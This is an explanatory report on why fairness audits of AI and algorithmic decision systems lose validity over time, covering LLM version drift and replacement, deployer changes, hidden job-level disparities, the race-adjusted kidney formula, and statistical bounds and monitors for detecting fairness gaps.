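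On 1 July 2026, Anthropic brought its Fable 5 model back into service with a new safety filter but the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On 8 October that year, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who looked only at the replies would not have known about either change. Facchini cites earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large differences between March and June 2023 in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code.

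### Thirteen months of simulated investments

Facchini repeated the same audit three times over 13 months to find out how long an audit stays accurate. Each request told a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitches differed only in the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university. The 36 names covered men and women from six origin groups. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

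This gave 216 different founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times on each pitch, making 5,400 decisions per pitch. The audits ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. They used 248,400 requests in total.

The main result is the elite premium, the extra money that went to founders from elite universities. A refusal counts as €0. To compare models that invest very different sums, Facchini also divides the premium by the spread of the amounts:

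d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

By September 2026, a customer could no longer use three of the four models from the first audit in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

### One name, two sets of results

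GPT-4.1 still favoured elite founders, but the premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and the effect size (d) from 0.47 to 0.37. Nearly all the fall came from the US universities. The gap between Harvard and Utah shrank from about €29,300 to €17,600, while the gaps between the two British and the two Chinese universities hardly changed. In 2025, the model had also given founders with French names more than those with white American names (d = 0.30), but a year later this advantage had disappeared.

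Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The evidence for each individual change is weaker, because none remains significant after correction for the number of tests when the unit of analysis is the 36 names rather than the thousands of individual answers. The effects of origin are especially uncertain because each group has only six names.

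The prompts were identical in both years, so the wording can't explain the change. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall in the elite premium either, because a repeat five weeks later gave a d of 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026. But the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually replied, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced it with something else.

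Other models were less steady over those five weeks. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 under the same name and settings. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, d fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although its premium had also varied considerably within the September run. Facchini repeated each audit only once, so nobody can say how much of this is normal variation. Normal variation this large would be almost as much of a problem as a real change for anyone relying on a single audit.

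### What the successors did

Facchini then compared each original model with the provider's successor. For OpenAI, both models' figures come from the same day in September 2026. For the other providers, the original model's figures are from 2025 and the successor's are from 2026.

| Provider | Elite premium, old model | Elite premium, successor | d, old model | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
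| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new models in all four pairs, but the size of the change in the premium depends on whether it is measured in euros or as d. Mistral's d more than doubled although its premium in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros while its d fell slightly. After correction across all comparisons, only DeepSeek's change in the euro premium was statistically significant.

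DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported a large improvement. But the gap in the chance of being funded rose from 7 percentage points to 33.

In October 2026, Facchini tested whether the premium depended on the industry, using six models and six pitches, from delivery logistics to second-hand children's clothes. Elite founders got more in 35 of the 36 combinations, and the difference was significant in 33. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium depended heavily on the pitch. In Mistral's model, for example, the largest premium was 2.7 times the smallest. An audit based on one pitch would have found the right direction almost every time, but the size it measured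 would not have applied to other industries.

### Did a fair model become unfair?

These results show audit figures going out of date, not a fair model becoming unfair, because every model favoured elite founders at every date. Facchini also doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to value it.

A narrow test could still have changed from a pass to a fail. The overall funding rates imply that DeepSeek's old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 55% of the others. If an auditor had applied the four-fifths convention to universities, the ratio of 0.89 would have passed. The difference of 7 points would also have passed a test that allowed up to 10. The successor funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63 and a difference of 34 points, so it would have failed both tests. But the old model passes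 only if the auditor ignores the funding amounts, which already favoured elite founders.

### How much warning customers get

Facchini also read the providers' public documentation and contracts in October 2026. The table shows how much notice they promise before retiring a generally available model, and what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice for a model in the study |
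|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Its model was still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek's model |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and companies can edit the documentation that sets out the notice periods. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which Facchini could not see.

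Facchini stresses that no notice period lasts a full year, which is how long New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. This comparison is a little harsh because a customer only needs enough time to test the replacement, and Facchini ran all the October audits in two days. Three months should be plenty for a firm that has a test ready and notices the announcement. Version drift is harder to handle because it may happen without an announced date. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but the documents Facchini read don't link any such change to GPT-4.1.

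### Does bias belong to the whole class of models?

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, while an audit is evidence about only one model on one date. The reasoning is that providers train their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite degrees. A new model will therefore probably share the old one's bias, even though the old audit doesn't cover the new model. If this is right, auditors could test models from several generations and providers together and get a result that still applies when any one model is replaced.

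The evidence is good for elite universities. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch and in nearly all combinations of model and industry. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, but fixed the predicted direction before the test across industries.

Race and gender gaps are less stable from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, then asked each model whether to offer a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended interviewing white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no detectable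 gap.

The direction of the lean therefore varied between language models, even between those from one company. But all 13 models from 2024 onwards leaned towards Black candidates, nine of them significantly before correction for multiple tests. The comparison with earlier models is weak because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023. That model also offered interviews to an unusually high share of candidates, 91%, so it may not represent its generation.

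A class-wide audit might therefore identify the direction of a bias for a few years, but an organisation with a numerical tolerance also needs to know its size. In the same study, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points while offering interviews to only 25% of candidates. That implies interview rates of about 28% for women and 22% for men, a ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, with a ratio of 0.98. An employer that switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3 Haiku would have gone from passing the four-fifths convention to narrowly failing it, with men now at a disadvantage.

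Models released at about the same time can also differ widely in bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) covered eleven models and found that the most biased had an average bias 8.1 times that of the least biased. Bias that weakens in one version can return in a later one. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined characters invented by five generations of GPT models and found that stereotypes of ethnicity and sexual orientation weakened up to GPT-4o, then often returned in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

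Sometimes any bias may be too small to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models applications for jobs and loans and descriptions of emergency patients, changing only the names. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which fits the small gaps Gao and colleagues found. The tests were too imprecise to rule out small ranking penalties in lending and medicine.

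The most likely explanation for the difference between universities and race is that developers work on how their models treat race but not on how they treat universities. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour first pushed it towards minority candidates and later towards neutrality. Developers have less reason to correct a preference for Harvard. Neither study tests this explanation, because the researchers could not see how the companies trained their models.

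### When the deployer makes the change

Deployers can also invalidate an audit's results, sometimes just by adding details to the instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring tests in which commercial and open models showed little racial or gender bias when told not to discriminate. They kept that instruction but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates and women.

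A gap of that size would exceed a 10-point tolerance that the same model had met in the simple test. This is the clearest example here of an apparently fair model becoming unfair after a realistic change, although the candidates were fictitious. The models' explanations would not have revealed the bias, because they sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect when they reworded their hiring instructions. The two results are compatible because a paraphrase doesn't change the task, while a top-10% rule makes the decision much more selective. Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false change because, in one set of reworded tests, Black applicants had been paired with weaker applications and appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The gap almost vanished when they compared the same applications. An auditor who repeats a test after a model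 change also has to keep the applications the same, because different ones may produce a gap that the model change didn't cause.

Organisations that run open models on their own computers often compress them through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score hadn't changed significantly, because the switches went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

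In the running example, compression could move half of group B's wrong flags onto seasonal workers without changing any of the rates the agency checks. Hua and colleagues found similar shifts between groups. Across the compressed versions of one model, biased answers fell by 10.3% in questions about short people and rose by 7% in questions about men. Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the stronger 4-bit methods. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The questions were hypothetical, so the results don't show how often compression would change a real hiring or lending decision.

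Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on an organisation's own examples, can change how fair the model is even when the examples are harmless. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) tested 235 versions of four open models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, using nearly 16,000 questions about nine kinds of social bias. Training small components inside the model usually disturbed fairness less than training an artificial prompt to put in front of each request. No method was best on every measure, and average scores often hid a decline for particular groups.

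In *mFARM* (2025), a study of medical decisions, fine-tuning made every model more accurate, while fairness stayed about the same in emergency triage and improved slightly in decisions about opioid painkillers. This is consistent with the comparison by Taraghi and colleagues, because the study used LoRA, one of the gentler methods they tested. An organisation can fine-tune a model without making it less fair, but it has to measure fairness afterwards.

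Stored memory can change a model's answers for one user without changing them for others. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models profiles of their users and asked them to interpret emotional situations in which the user's background should not have mattered. Performance changed significantly in 11 models, usually for the worse, and answers changed more often for users with disadvantaged profiles. The profile doesn't have to state the user's group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models infer gender and race from stereotypical cues such as hobbies, and for some groups keep doing so even after the user corrects them. Neither study tested hiring or lending, but a fairness audit that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss both effects.

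## What if the system was unfair all along, or the standard has changed?

A gap found after launch may be new, or it may have been there when the system passed. Running the new test on the launch data can show which. If the gap shows up there too, the system hasn't drifted and the first check missed something, as with the parents whom Amsterdam never checked. This works only if the organisation kept the launch data and the old version of the model, and the data contains what the new test needs.

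An unfair system can pass a fairness test because the test measures the wrong outcome, uses an average that hides a gap between groups, relies on unrealistic cases or covers only part of the system.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Equalized odds, precision and calibration are all measured against recorded outcomes, so they can miss unfairness when those records are wrong. In the running example, the model passed with 200 applications recorded as incorrect in each group. Suppose investigators had wrongly marked 50 of group B's correct applications as incorrect, and the model flagged 40 of those 50. The model would then have flagged 120 of group B's 150 truly incorrect applications and 120 of its 850 correct ones. The launch table would still show the same results for both groups, but group B's true false positive rate would be 14% rather than 10%, and its true precision would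 be 50% rather than 67%.

The recorded outcome can also be accurate but the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. This care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted what a patient would cost. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

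The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. The hospital automatically selected patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

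An audit that compared predicted with actual costs could not have found the problem, because neither figure measured illness. A demographic parity test would have been misleading, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) conclude in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit has to start before the organisation settles on an objective. Otherwise the audit may certify an unequal policy because the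 model carries it out consistently.

### A pass that held only on average

In June 2026 the trade press reported on a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass audits but put Black and Asian applicants at a disadvantage for particular jobs. The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random players, then uses it to decide which applicants to recommend.

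Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, well above the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. The company's researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately, and the job-level results were worse. The researchers counted a job as failing if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was still significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested.

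| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to failing positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two effects cancel out. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana says this is roughly what the study found. The published figures suggest a less symmetrical pattern. Only 0.5% of positions failed for white applicants, so few positions disadvantaged them strongly enough to cancel the failures for other groups. More often,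 averaging across positions diluted those failures. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. A tool recommends 250 people from group A for each job, but 260 from group B for the first and 190 for the second. The overall rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90, but the ratio for the second job is 0.76.

Both articles also say that 26% of Black applicants applied to failing positions. In the paper, that figure refers to applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

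These models may not have been unfair from the start. The company says it removes bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it paid found that it had constrained all seven models they inspected to pass the four-fifths rule in training. Some models may therefore have passed in training for their own position and then failed on the people who actually applied, which would be distribution shift. Bommasani and colleagues combine all of a position's applications, so we can't tell from their results whether a model was unfair from the start or became unfair later.

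About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the failures. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and a failed ratio does not by itself make a model illegal. An employer could still easily pass an official audit with such a tool. New York City's guidance for its hiring law includes a sample calculation that appears to merge data from several employers.

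The study also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions for each position were independent. Comparing groups would not reveal this harm, because each model could treat every group equally while the same individuals were never recommended.

### Tests that were simpler than the job

In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks gave the same model a simple test and one with a company description and a strict selection rule, which brought out gaps of up to 12 points. The model already tended to favour Black and female candidates under those added conditions, so an employer who introduced them would expose an existing tendency that the simple test had missed.

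Predicting which details will matter is hard. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for only a yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

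Removing names from the test or from real applications doesn't guarantee fairness. Some open models favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore and found that they inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or white men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, five models favoured women even when told to ignore name and gender. An employer in Singapore therefore can't rely on a test from Japan or the United States to show even which group the bias favours.

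All these candidates were fictitious or altered, so the experiments show that simple tests can miss a bias but don't measure how often deployed hiring systems have one.

### Parts that passed and a whole that did not

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of language models that discuss a patient before deciding how urgent the case is. They took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. Five copies of a model first answered alone, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tried five models with four patterns of communication, for a total of 20 kinds of team.

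Urgency runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. In all 20 kinds of team, the Black version of a patient got more urgent treatment on average than the white version, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels. For one team built from Llama, a gap of 0.06 meant that 22 of 360 paired decisions rated the Black version one level more urgent and none rated the white version more urgent. Accuracy was almost equal for the two versions, so every team would have passed an accuracy check. A doctor reading any one record would also have missed the gap, because each decision looked reasonable by itself and the gap appears only when the two versions are compared. Wang and colleagues consider the gap harmful even though it speeds up care for Black patients, because urgent places are limited and should depend on need.

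The members were not fair, though. Working alone, each model changed its answer with the patient's race in 6% to 11% of readings, mostly in the same direction, so the paired test would have detected this before anyone built a team. The paper also reports that every model has at least one communication pattern that preserves or widens its gap. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for Mistral's model the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 levels between patterns even in the members' first answers, which the pattern can't yet affect. Across all 20 kinds of team, the average gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. Discussion failed to remove the bias, but there is little sign that it generally made it worse.

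The paper's one example of a new bias concerns sex. When copies of Qwen3 communicated through a central member, the recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases during the discussion, each time towards men. There was no gap between men and women at the start or in the final decisions, so the shift would not have affected any patient's scan. The researchers call this reading exploratory.

Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding race from it, barely changed the race gap (by at most about 0.02 levels), because the members' urgency scores already reflected race. Asking every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Hiding race from all members removed the gap by design, with almost no loss of accuracy. But that wouldn't help where other details reveal race, as in the résumés.

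Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, argue that only a decision system can be fair or unfair, because predictions don't affect people until somebody acts on them. In the running example, the model wrongly flags 80 people in each group. If caseworkers investigate everyone it flags in group B but only half of those it flags in group A, 80 people in B and about 40 in A face a groundless investigation. The welfare system is then plainly unfair, even though the model still passes every test.

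Scantamburlo and colleagues go further and say that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness. The health-care score is a difficult case for this view, because the hospital applied the same cut-off to everyone and the harm came from what the score measured. Scantamburlo and colleagues could reply that using a cost prediction to allocate care was itself a decision. That is true, but an auditor would still have had to examine the model to discover the problem. Audits should therefore test both the model and what people do with it.

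### A formula that medicine stopped accepting

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. Before 2021, US laboratories typically reported two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, kidney specialist Pranav Garimella told HCPLive. The race adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by 16% to 21%, according to The Root.

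Defenders of the race adjustment argued that it made the estimate more accurate. Studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people. If those levels did not come from worse kidney function, a formula that ignored race would make Black patients look sicker than they were. The adjustment was meant to keep the estimate calibrated in both groups, in the sense used for risk scores.

The race adjustment also delayed treatment. In the United States, patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 19 without the adjustment would have had an estimate of 22 or 23 with it, and would have had to wait until their kidneys got worse. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658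 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner if the formula left out race.

Critics questioned the evidence for the adjustment, including claims about muscle mass, and argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, and a new equation without race followed in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. The US transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022.

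The accuracy objection still applies after the change. If creatinine differs on average between groups with equally healthy kidneys, no single formula based on creatinine, age and sex can be right on average for both. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, for example by leading a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a medicine. One answer is to measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes equations that use it alone or with creatinine. The paper also shows that the old racial category covered different populations. The Black participants in the US research were African Americans, while a European group recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

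### Did the kidney equation become unfair?

One answer is that the formula became unfair when the standard changed. It gave the same results in 2022 as it had ten years earlier, but doctors had stopped accepting race as an input, even one meant to improve accuracy, and gave more weight to delayed transplants. On this view, a hospital that used the formula in 2012 met the standard of its time.

The other answer is that the formula was always unfair and doctors took decades to notice. Black patients lost waiting time regardless of what their doctors believed. This answer is strongest if the race adjustment overstated their kidney function. Zelnick and colleagues found that the common estimates matched direct measurements poorly. That weakens the old defence of the adjustment, but it doesn't by itself show that leaving out race makes the estimates more accurate.

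If the formula became unfair, it is enough to stop using it, but if it was always unfair, the patients it delayed are also owed redress. The transplant network did both. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to search the records of Black patients on their lists and backdate the waiting time of anyone who would have reached 20 earlier without the adjustment. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time, according to HealthDay, and the policy was associated with more transplants for Black candidates. Garimella said that it had not reduced transplants for other groups.

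The remedy reached only some of the people affected. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) counted 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 had waiting time restored, including one who gained 21 years. Another 104 got nothing because the hospital didn't have their old laboratory results, and nine had died. The policy also can't help patients who never got onto a waiting list because the formula made their kidneys look too healthy for a referral.

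## Can stricter tests or monitoring prevent it?

Stricter tests and monitoring can only partly prevent a system from becoming unfair. Before launch, an agency can prove that a model will stay within a fairness tolerance if the population changes by no more than a stated amount, or only in a stated way, but it can't prove this for every possible future. Monitoring can shorten the time before somebody notices a gap, provided that the agency learns enough true outcomes and knows which groups people belong to, but it doesn't stop the gap from opening.

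### Guarantees for a limited change

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a fairness gap could become in the worst case. The agency states how far each group's data might move, and the calculation assumes the least favourable change within those limits. If only the base rates change, the error rates stay fixed, and the gap in selection rates between two groups can't exceed:

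old gap + (A's change in base rate × A's TPR − FPR difference) + (B's change in base rate × B's TPR − FPR difference)

In the running example, the old gap is zero and the difference between the true and false positive rates is 0.7 in both groups. If B's base rate can move by up to 20 points and A's can't move, the gap can reach 14 points, which is the gap that opened when B's base rate rose from 20% to 40%. An agency with a 10-point tolerance could promise at launch that the model will pass as long as the two base rates move by no more than about 14 points in total. The bound doesn't account for the direction of the changes, so if both base rates can move by 20 points, it allows a gap of 28 points, even though no gap opens when they rise together.

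A change in the mix of inputs needs a different bound. For each kind of application, let w be its new share of the group divided by its old share, and let s be the group's selection rate. Each group can then add at most this much to the gap:

√(s × (1 − s) × variance of w)

Suppose one kind of application grows from a tenth of group B's total to a fifth, and the rest shrink in proportion. Then w is 2 for that kind and 0.89 for the others, the variance of w is 0.11, and the bound is 14 points. But B's selection rate can rise by at most 8.4 points, even if the model flags every application of the growing kind. The bound is loose because it depends on how many applications the model flags, but not on which ones.

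Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with US census records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predict income and comparing women with men. Within states, the share of high earners changed much more over time than the inputs did, so they used the first bound. It overestimated the real change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the inputs differed more, and the second bound was useful only at some decision thresholds. The two bounds can't simply be combined when base rates and inputs change together. This limits their use because, according to Barrainkua and colleagues, most real changes involve both.

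*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a method that builds the fairness limit into training. Shifty covers a change in how common one characteristic is, such as seasonal work. The user supplies the future share of seasonal workers, or a range for it. The method assumes that future seasonal workers will otherwise resemble earlier seasonal workers, and that other people will resemble earlier people who weren't seasonal workers.

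Shifty trains a candidate model, then tests it on launch data reweighted to resemble the future population. Suppose seasonal workers submit 5% of group B's correct applications at launch, and the agency thinks this could rise to 25%. The model wrongly flags 30% of their correct applications and 10% of the others, so B's false positive rate is 11% at launch. In the test, each seasonal worker's record counts five times and each other record 0.79 times, which gives a rate of 15%. Shifty then adds a margin for sampling error. With 800 correct applications and 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 19%, so the model would pass a rule requiring a rate below 20%. If the agency allowed for seasonal workers' share rising to 30%, the upper limit would be just over 20%, and Shifty would reject the model.

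When no candidate passes, Shifty returns no model. Giguere and colleagues prove that any model it does return meets the criterion after the change with at least the chosen probability. However, the version they tested relies on an approximation that can fail in small datasets. On US census data and the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after the change, while Shifty did not. With enough training data, its models were as accurate as models without a guarantee. But the researchers created the changes by resampling, so the assumptions were true by design. A real agency has to guess the range, and the guarantee no longer applies if the guess is wrong or if the new seasonal workers differ from the old ones.

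### Why no test can cover every future

Suppose a model flags every application with three or more registered addresses and no others. Later, every correct application in group B might list three addresses, while every correct application in group A lists one. The false positive rate would then be 100% in B and 0% in A. Launch data can't rule this out because they don't show who will apply later.

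Any model that treats some applications differently from others would become unfair in some possible future. The only models that satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds in every future are those that flag everyone, flag no one, or flag people at random with the same chance for each person. A rule that required fairness in every possible future would therefore exclude every useful model.

A long record of fair decisions doesn't guarantee that a system will stay fair. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that, without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can easily measure fairness over a finite series of decisions but not over an infinite one. An agency can find out how fair its first 10,000 decisions were, but later decisions could still move the long-run average to any level.

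### Adding up small excesses

A simple monitor measures the fairness gap in each period and raises an alarm if it is too large. According to Narla, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does this with live data, raising an alarm when a period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This kind of monitor can miss a gap that stays slightly too large for a long time.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excesses instead. Narla's version allows a gap in selection rates of 0.1, plus 0.01 of slack so that tiny excesses don't count. In the usual form of the method, the total can't fall below zero:

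new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − 0.11)

The alarm sounds when the total passes 0.1. After group B's base rate doubled in the running example, the gap was 0.14, which adds 0.03 per period. The total therefore reaches 0.12 and sets off the alarm in the fourth period, which takes a year if the agency measures quarterly. A gap of 0.12 would take eleven periods to set off the alarm, and a gap of 0.105 would never do so.

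Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after adjusting the models' thresholds to reduce their gaps, and then simulated a steady loss of 60% of each adjustment's effect. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of the simulated change and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven reached a gap of about 0.13, but the simulation ended before the total was high enough to trigger a flag.

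The test shows how the alarm behaves, but it can't show how often real models drift, because Narla chose the size of every change. All five later alarms also came from one set of law school records. The nine early alarms may be the most practical result, since some of those models had improved enough for a one-off audit to record a success.

### A running estimate with an error margin

Henzinger, Karimi and two colleagues designed a monitor that updates its estimate of a system's fairness after every decision and reports how far off the estimate might be. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), they apply it to a bank whose loans change people's credit scores. The monitor estimates the difference between two groups' average scores, so it measures the effect of the bank's decisions and not only the decisions themselves.

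An ordinary average would mix old scores with new ones. To avoid this, the monitor needs to know how much each event changes the group's average. In the example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so the average of a group of N people moves by 1/N. For each new applicant, the monitor:

1. subtracts the total change so far from the applicant's score, to estimate what it would have been at the start;
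2. averages these adjusted scores;
3. adds the total change back to get the current average;
4. updates the total change once the applicant repays or defaults.

In a group of ten people, the first applicant has a score of 6 and repays, which raises the group's average by 0.1. The second has a score of 5, which the monitor adjusts to 4.9, and also repays, which raises the average by another 0.1. The third has a score of 7, adjusted to 6.8. The adjusted scores average 5.9, and adding back the total change of 0.2 gives a current average of 6.1.

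If scores run from 0 to c, the monitor has seen t people from the group and the accepted chance of error is δ, the margin is:

c × √(2 × ln(2/δ) / t)

The guarantee is conservative, so it requires a lot of data. The monitor would need about 3,500 people from each group to estimate the difference between the groups to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale with 95% confidence.

In simulations, the estimates matched the true difference, and each update took about three microseconds. But the simulated bank saw a random member of the population at each step, and the monitor received each repayment outcome immediately. Real applicants are not a random sample, and repayment can take years. The monitor also needs the exact effect of each loan on the average, which a real bank would have to estimate.

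The 95% guarantee applies to each moment separately, so a monitor that runs for years will sometimes be wrong. If an agency tests a fair model every month at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes some monitors whose error bound covers the whole run and others with weaker bounds for each moment. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for data that arrive over time. These tests check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, while most earlier tests check whether it differs from zero.

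### How many known outcomes does a monitor need?

Suppose the false positive rate is 10% in group A and 15% in group B. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

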